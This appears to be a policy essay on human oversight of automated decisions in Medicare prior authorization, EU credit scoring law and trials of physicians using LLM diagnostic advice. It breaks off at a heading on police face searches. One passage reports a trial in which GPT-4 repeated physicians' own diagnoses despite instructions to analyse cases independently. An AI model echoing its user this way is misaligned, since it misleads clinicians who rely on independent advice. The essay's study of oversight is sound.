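Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that these plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Nobody appealed the remaining 2.8 million or so. People with strong cases are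 probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume the same success rate for the rest. But if only a quarter of those denials were wrong, that would be about 700,000 requests wrongly denied.

Wrong approvals also do some harm. An unnecessary operation exposes the patient to surgical risks, and everyone who pays premiums or taxes shares the cost. A clinic could learn which phrases trigger automatic approval and put them in every request. An insurer that lets software approve treatment therefore still needs to audit a sample of the approvals.

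### The insurers' case for using software

Insurers' best argument is speed. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which reviews requests for Medicare in Oklahoma, says its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports this figure, which comes from the company and excludes requests with weaker data.

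Software may also be more consistent than people, who can interpret the same criterion differently. A fixed program treats identical files the same way, but it also repeats any mistake in every similar file.

Some of the care that insurers question looks wasteful. Medicare's average spending on each use of skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. A person or program that approved every request would do nothing to limit such spending.

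A one-way restriction preserves most of these advantages, because software can still approve clear cases immediately and flag weak ones for a clinician. The insurer mainly loses the ability to refuse instantly. CBS News cites a survey in which 84% of commercial insurers said they used AI tools. Insurers have consistently said that they do not use AI to deny prior authorization, and if that is true, the restriction should be little burden to them.

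### How other states have written the rule

Maryland's HB 820 (2025) closely follows California's wording. Texas's SB 815 (2025) bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part, but allows such systems for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's HB 2175 (2025) instead requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity, use independent judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

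The Texas rule looks stricter than California's, but people could disagree about whether software that flags a request for possible refusal has made part of the decision. Arizona's rule deals more directly with what happens after the request is flagged, although the word "solely" could allow a doctor to glance at the file and then agree with the software. In any of these states, a regulator can easily check whether a doctor signed a refusal, but would find it much harder to check whether the doctor thought about the request.

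### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including epidural injections for back pain. A technology company in each state reviews authorization requests. Doctors can treat patients without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

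CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician working with the company to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before the company refuses it. It does not require this confirmation for approvals. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.

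Companies can also dismiss a request without considering medical need, for example because the patient's Medicare number is invalid. A dismissal isn't formally a refusal, but the doctor still has to correct and resend the request.

WISeR's clinician rule applies to refusals, whereas California also forbids software to delay care. Delays have caused much of the trouble in the pilot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. The records include a request that went unanswered for 83 days, and complaints from medical staff about patients who had not been refused treatment but were crying in pain while they waited for it.

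About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. This decision to fail open was probably right, given how unequal the two errors are. But it didn't remove the delays. In March one Ohio provider reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes with a decision.

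CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from their refusals, so the clinicians who are supposed to catch wrong refusals work for companies that may lose money when they catch one. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, companies are not paid for overturned refusals and can earn only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments for poor quality, but EFF found that a low quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5–10%.

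In the first three months, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* states that "No request is declined by technology alone", which may well be true. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that by the end of March, CMS had written to four of the six companies about problems including backlogs and denial patterns it questioned.

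Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett's comparison of the six states with the rest of the country is the best evidence on results so far. From January to June, epidural injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that the drop in injections shrank from roughly 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, so early disruption may explain part of the overall decline.

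Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. They compared states that had the new approval requirement with states that did not, so the results don't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the requirement itself.

### Cigna, UnitedHealth and what a signature proves

EFF argues that a human reviewer is "probably not enough" to protect patients, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. EFF thinks the protection depends on reviewers having enough time to assess each request and the authority to override the software. Disputes over two large insurers concern these conditions.

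In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case they denied through a system called PxDx. The system flagged claims whose diagnosis was not one Cigna accepted for the treatment, and doctors could then sign the denials in batches.

Cigna disputed the report. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That is an important difference from prior authorization, though a denied claim could still leave a patient with a bill. Cigna is still fighting a lawsuit over the system.

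Nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short would not meet SB 1120's requirement to consider the patient's circumstances, even though a licensed doctor signed every denial.

The UnitedHealth case is more about who makes the decision. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others in a database. In 2022 Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

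HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to naviHealth's internal documents, the company set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, someone with a 20-day estimate could have stayed only about five hours beyond that. Staff would then have had almost no freedom to reject the tool's estimate, even if it was still called advice.

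The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals. The reversals are a reason to worry about the other 998 denials, but they can't show that 90% of those were wrong.

No court has yet ruled on whether the tool improperly replaced doctors' judgment. In February 2025 a judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed. In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built the tool and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. By the summer, the case was nearing a decision on whether it could cover a class of patients.

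### When every file has already failed a test

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 treatment requests, of which 900 meet its criteria. Its software approves 700, all correctly, and sends the other 300 to clinicians. The software has refused no requests, and 200 of the 300 sent to clinicians should be approved.

Clinicians know that the software has already approved the easy cases, so they know it did not approve any of the files they receive. Even if the screen shows no score or recommendation, a file's presence in the queue works as a recommendation to refuse. Automation bias makes clinicians more likely to follow it, as does a heavy workload.

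| What the clinicians do with the 300 files | Correctly approved | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all of them carefully | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Read a typical half and refuse the rest unread | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refuse all of them unread | 0 | 200 | 100 |

In all three cases, the insurer could truthfully say that software never denied care. Cohere Health, the WISeR company for Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, officials estimated that only 62% of requests there were approved on the first try. Some of the others may have lacked paperwork or deserved refusal, so this figure does not show that clinicians were deferring to the software, but the company's statement does not rule that out.

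Careful reading also takes a lot of time. The 300 files would take 50 hours at ten minutes each, compared with six minutes at 1.2 seconds each.

Better software can make the problem worse. If it correctly approved 850 requests instead of 700, the clinicians would receive 150 files, only 50 of which would meet the criteria. A reviewer who refused every file without reading it would be right two times out of three, and would have even less reason to look for the 50 patients who should be treated.

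One remedy is to mix in files that the software would approve. If the insurer added 300 of these unmarked, the clinicians would see 600 files, of which 500 met the criteria, and could infer little from a file's presence in the queue. The insurer should approve those 300 patients' treatment immediately and give the clinicians copies of the files, so that nobody waits because of the test. If a clinician refused 60 of the copies, the insurer would know that the clinician was probably refusing many other valid requests too.

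This doubles the clinicians' work. Adding only 30 files would increase their work by a tenth and would still reveal anyone who refused everything. But it would hardly change the odds that the next file deserved approval.

Hiding the software's result from clinicians does little without such mixing, since they already know why they have the file. It can also withhold useful information, such as that a scan is missing. Clinicians could instead record a provisional decision before seeing the software's reasons and the exact passage it relied on. That might help in cases like one that James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, described to KFF Health News, the news service behind the CBS News article. He said he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. It is unclear whether software or a person made that mistake, but a reviewer who had to look at the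 passage would have had a good chance of catching it.

Airports already use a version of mixing. They insert images of fictional weapons into baggage X-rays to keep screeners alert and measure how many of the images screeners miss. It is unclear whether any health insurer has tried mixing or hiding results in its reviews.

Neither remedy helps a patient whose file nobody opens. SB 1120 gives insurers five business days to decide most requests made before treatment and at most 72 hours for urgent ones. The regulator can fine an insurer that is late. A stronger rule would treat a request as approved if the insurer missed the deadline. The insurer would then bear the consequences of its own delay, but it would sometimes have to pay for treatment that a clinician would have refused.

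## European credit scoring: when a score counts as a decision

A company that supplies scores can argue, much as an insurer can when its software only sorts files, that somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued this in a dispute with a woman who had been refused a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

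### How the case began

SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay their debts by placing each person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. A woman whom the court papers call OQ applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not tell her which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It also said that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions.

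The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to intervene. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

### The three conditions of Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes the right. It has three conditions:

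1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. The court applied this condition to the score, which SCHUFA's software produces automatically, and not to the lender's refusal.
3. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that such a score affects the person significantly.

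The score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA wanted the court to look only at the last step, where a bank might have an employee review the application. But that review doesn't make the score any less automated, and could help SCHUFA only under the third condition, if employees approved enough low-scoring applicants to show that the score didn't determine the outcome.

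The court also worried about a gap in the law. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain OQ's score to her, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling, because Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided this authorisation, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, as the National Law Review explains.

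### One score, three lenders

The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use scores and did not investigate the matter itself. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, the score therefore counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same SCHUFA score could be a decision with one lender and advice with another, depending on how each uses it.

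The finding can be hard to make even with full information. In this invented example, three lenders each receive 100 applications from people with low scores. The second column of figures shows what their staff would have done without seeing the score.

| Lender | Refused with the score | Refused without it | Refusals due to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| B | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 40 |

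Lenders A and B both refuse almost everyone with a low score. But lender B would have refused most of them even without the score, perhaps because their incomes were too low for the loans they wanted. The score causes eight times as many refusals at lender C as at B, even though C approves 40 of its applicants and so appears to use more judgment.

A court that looked only for refusals in "almost all cases" would group A with B, although the score has much more influence at A and C than at B. SCHUFA would find it even harder to classify the lenders, because it sends all three the same kind of number and may not learn how they use it. The lenders themselves usually know only the first column of figures.

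The ruling also addressed only the consequences of a bad score. A bank might refuse nearly everyone below a cut-off but carefully assess everyone above it, in which case the score would determine the outcome only for the first group.

### What changed after the ruling

SCHUFA responded that most of its business customers considered the score important but did not usually base a decision on it alone. That is hard to reconcile with the Wiesbaden court's finding. But SCHUFA's claim rules out little, because a lender could also check an applicant's income and still refuse everyone with a low score.

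In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what explanation people are owed for an automated credit assessment, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of which personal data the agency had used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

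SCHUFA has since developed a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that consumers can calculate themselves. This addresses OQ's complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't make lenders rely on the score any less. In 2024, the German government proposed new scoring rules that would have addressed the doubts about German law, but the bill lapsed before the early election of 2025.

The ruling has implications beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do the preparatory work for other people's decisions. For example, if an employer buys software that ranks job applicants and almost never looks below the top ten when choosing whom to interview, an applicant in fiftieth place could argue that the ranking was a decision.

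### Article 18: data that may be kept but not used

OQ also said that some of her data was wrong. Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data require the company to partly restrict its use while the company checks. During that time, the company may store the data, but it may use it in other ways only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for reasons of important public interest.

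Suppose a credit agency's file shows an unpaid phone bill that the customer says she paid. If the agency had to delete disputed entries immediately, people could clear genuine debts from their files just by disputing them, but if it kept using this one, she could lose a loan over a mistake before anyone had looked into it. Article 18 lets the agency keep the entry but stops it from using the entry in a score or sending it to a bank. The agency also has to tell any company that has already received the entry about this restriction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

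A person can ask for the same restriction in three other situations: when the processing is unlawful but she doesn't want the data erased, when the company no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim, and when she has objected to the processing and the company is considering whether its reasons outweigh hers.

The GDPR's introductory text suggests ways to enforce the restriction, such as moving the data to another system or making it unavailable to users. It also calls for technical measures that stop anyone from changing the data. Before lifting the restriction, the company must inform the person, so she can object if the agency has wrongly concluded that the bill is unpaid.

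Article 18 has two weaknesses in credit scoring. First, companies must act on requests without undue delay but can take up to a month, and the customer may need the loan sooner. Second, if the agency blocked the customer's whole file, the bank would receive no score and might refuse the loan for that reason. Blocking only the disputed entry would protect the customer better.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

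Article 22 applies to decisions about particular people, while the EU's AI Act classifies systems before anyone uses them. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an AI system is high-risk if its maker intends it for a listed purpose, such as credit scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that make and use them have duties such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight.

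Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting scanned payslips by date.
- Improving work that a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of a loan officer's letter.
- Detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a branch that has begun to refuse unusually many applicants, as long as the system does not replace or influence the earlier assessments without proper human review.
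- Preparing for an assessment, for example by collecting an applicant's documents in one file.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or economic situation. The CJEU had treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling, so it would not be exempt as the last kind, even if SCHUFA only supplied information, as it claimed. An AI system that calculates people's credit scores is therefore high-risk even if every lender ignores the scores.

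The AI Act does not cover every credit score. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, some automated decision-making systems are not AI systems because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. A simple table that assigns fixed points for income and missed payments might fall outside the Act, but Article 22 could still apply to it.

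The Commission's guidance, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, also deals with attempts to avoid the high-risk class. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a company cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on what the system is for. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, explains that a company relying on the exemption must assess its own system and document the result before selling the system or putting it into use.

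A company might also divide one system into several apparently minor ones. A lender could use one program to extract an applicant's income, a second to summarise her spending and a third to rank the files by priority. The maker of each could call it preparatory, although together they might largely determine who gets a loan. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission would assess such programs as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision, and would treat connected AI agents the same way. The Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) notes that companies may still be able to classify genuinely separable components individually.

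Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidance is not binding and that only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Addleshaw Goddard gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Until December 2027, lenders and credit agencies in the EU have to follow Article 22 of the GDPR but not these duties.

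### Proposals to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Addleshaw Goddard describes two changes. Article 22 would list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could also rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision.

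The second change matters to lenders that want to approve or refuse loans online within seconds. On a strict reading, automation is hardly ever "necessary" for the contract, because an employee could almost always decide instead. The change would remove that obstacle and make some automated decisions easier to justify. It would not reverse the SCHUFA ruling, because a score could still count as a decision.

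EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft discussed in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, left the change out. Part of it returned in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note that keeps the prohibition but clarifies in the law's introductory text that a decision need not be one that only a machine could make. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

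The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and may have changed this wording further. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own in February. The member states and Parliament can begin negotiating only after that, so Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

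### The United Kingdom's reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU, and then replaced that article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in effect since February 2026, generally allow significant automated decisions if the company tells the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

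The British rules treat a decision as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". Companies must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This should prevent a company from avoiding the safeguards by having an employee sign off without opening the file.

A British applicant in OQ's position might still find it harder to challenge the credit agency. The new definition focuses on the person who takes part in the decision, and that person would normally work for the lender. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, so it is unclear whether they would treat a score as a decision in its own right.

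### Real influence or formal role?

All these rules have to separate advice from decisions, and each relies on different evidence.

| Rule | What decides whether it applies | How a company might try to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the lender draws on the score | Keep no record of how often low scores lead to refusals |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | What the system is for, how much it influences decisions and whether it profiles people | Describe the purpose narrowly or split the system up |
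| UK rules | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Add a reviewer who hardly ever disagrees |

SCHUFA argued for a formal test, under which only the company that signs or refuses the contract makes a decision. This test is easy to apply because everyone can tell in advance who has that power. A credit agency can plan its business without investigating its customers, and regulators do not have to study thousands of loan files. But the test would also let a lender rely on a score instead of its own judgment while the agency that calculated the score avoided the rules on automated decisions.

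The CJEU's test of real influence makes this harder, but it also creates some uncertainty. When an agency calculates a score, it cannot be sure whether it is making a decision, because that depends on what a bank does later. If a bank raises its cut-off or tells its staff to make fewer exceptions, the agency's legal position could change even though its software has not. An agency can ask its customers for assurances, but they have little reason to admit that they follow the score automatically.

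There is also a risk of treating too much advice as a decision. A lender might rely heavily on a score because it predicts defaults well, and ignoring it could lead to loans that people cannot repay. Under the CJEU's ruling, lenders can still rely on good scores if they have a legal basis for automated decisions and provide safeguards, such as a chance to contest the result. These safeguards are most useful to people whose scores are wrong.

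The AI Act's rule on profiling avoids some of the uncertainty because a company can usually tell before launch whether its system evaluates people, without knowing how much anyone will rely on the result. The rule therefore also covers scores that have no influence. That seems tolerable when the rule imposes duties, but it would be harder to defend if the rule imposed a ban.

Where the score's influence matters, lenders could measure it more often. Like an insurer's clinicians, loan officers could record a provisional decision before they see the score, and the lender could compare it with the final one. At lender A in the example above, staff would provisionally refuse 20 of the 100 low-scoring applicants and end up refusing 95. The comparison would be imperfect, because staff who knew the score was coming might put little effort into the provisional decision, but it would give a regulator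 better evidence than the lender's assurance that the score was only advice.

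## Whether people treat advice as advice: experiments and police face searches

A lender that calls a score "only advice" is relying on its loan officers to notice when the score is wrong. Researchers can test whether people notice by giving them advice with known errors. Recent such trials, mostly with physicians, found that people follow some bad advice and ignore some good advice. American police have used face recognition for years under policies that treat a match as a lead and not as grounds for arrest, so their record shows how well such a policy works in practice.

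### When the automation breaks down

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work, for example by recommending a treatment as well as making a diagnosis, or if it did more of the work within one stage.

The experiments measured different things, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported effect sizes. Onnasch's team therefore ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and the results from worst to best, treating results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, −1 that it always went with worse performance, and 0 that there was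 no pattern.

More automation generally improved routine performance while the automation worked, with an average of 0.51 across the 16 experiments that measured it. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had received more help did worse on average (−0.34 across nine experiments).

Both effects were larger in six experiments that compared a system that only gathered or analysed information with one that also helped to choose an action. The effects averaged 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch's team suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of what is happening, so they are better prepared to take over. This is a reason to give the public health agency's staff a table of admissions instead of a finished warning to approve.

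The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. The results for each experiment suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a failure. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system.

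A "failure" in these figures was also a complete breakdown, after which the participant had to take over. A language model that makes a wrong diagnosis keeps working, and its answer may look as good as a correct one. The meta-analysis is therefore only indirect evidence about whether people notice bad advice.

### Physicians who received wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more direct test, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three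 of the six cases.

Three physicians then scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

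The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Few hospitals would keep using a system that was wrong half the time. But the physicians had over 12 minutes a case to catch the errors, while Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds.

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect, with suggestions that were wrong less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the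 figures were about 80% and 20%.

Some of those mistakes might have happened anyway, because a case that misleads software may also mislead a person. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* accounted for this by also generating suggestions that the physician never saw. When the AI was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 56.9% of consultations if they saw its suggestion and 40.4% if they did not. The advice might have caused this difference of about 16 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting every shared mistake as deference will therefore exaggerate automation bias.

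How much people say they trust a system is also a poor predictor of what they will do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants said they trusted the incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

### Good advice that people ignore

Advice often improves decisions, even when people use it imperfectly. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 had the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without AI.

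GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so the participants would have done better on these cases by copying its answers. In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Participants corrected only 85 of these errors after GPT-5's answer appeared on the screen.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which AI assistance with chest X-rays did not help radiologists on average, although the AI was more accurate on one measure than 78% of the 227 participants. The researchers concluded that the radiologists had given the AI's output too little weight, which they call automation neglect.

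An operator who limits a system to advice will therefore probably lose some of its accuracy as well as avoid some of its errors. This doesn't mean GPT-5 should diagnose kidney patients by itself. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that a written case presents selected information about a single diagnosis, while real clinical information is fragmented and much of it is irrelevant. But letting people overrule the system doesn't always improve decisions, so an operator needs to count the good advice that staff reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

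### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy for automation bias is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgment. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

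However, less deference does not necessarily mean better decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians see analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own decisions. Physicians who decided first averaged 82%, and those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, compared with 75% for physicians without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, seeing the AI's analysis first was significantly better, by about 9 points.

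The advice contained no planted errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians did with its help. When advice is that good, deferring to it usually improves the score. Deciding before seeing the advice should help more when the advice is worse, but this trial didn't test that. Even in this trial, physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps dropped in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI.

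The trial also found a flaw in its method of having physicians decide first. Physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A more reliable design would have the AI generate its analysis before it received the physician's answer.

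Bentegeac and colleagues also had participants answer first, and report that only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appears to count all the initially correct answers, including those GPT-5 agreed with, so the figure doesn't show how often participants resisted a wrong suggestion.

Their trial also supports the worry that people put little effort into a provisional decision when they know help is coming. The group that would receive advice got 25.4% of cases right before seeing it, compared with 37.2% in the group that received none. The advised group had less experience, which may explain part of the gap. The same problem is likely when provisional decisions are used to measure a score's influence on loan officers. Sometimes not showing the score at all could be a way to check for it.

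### Explanations, warnings and lists

An explanation might help people spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output in different forms: one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and one saw step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

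Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not produce a statistically significant gain. The researchers' other results give little support to their conclusion that explanations help physicians find and correct the AI's errors. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time whether or not they saw the reasoning. In cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so better advice may explain some of the improvement.

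Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, giving its wrong top answer up to 80% of the time. Ranking the options amounts to recommending the first one, even though a list of alternatives looks more like evidence than a recommendation. Physicians routinely make such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too early. To provide evidence without a recommendation, an operator would have to leave out the ranking, and probably the diagnoses too, and show something like the relevant measurements and past scans.

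Warning people about particular cases looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its answers contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, although the plausible range for the difference is 1.4 to 13.9 points.

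The traffic light gave the physicians new information as well as a reason to pay attention, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. People had also inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers. The other models might be much worse at catching an error that ChatGPT made by itself, because they could easily make the same one.

### Face searches in police investigations

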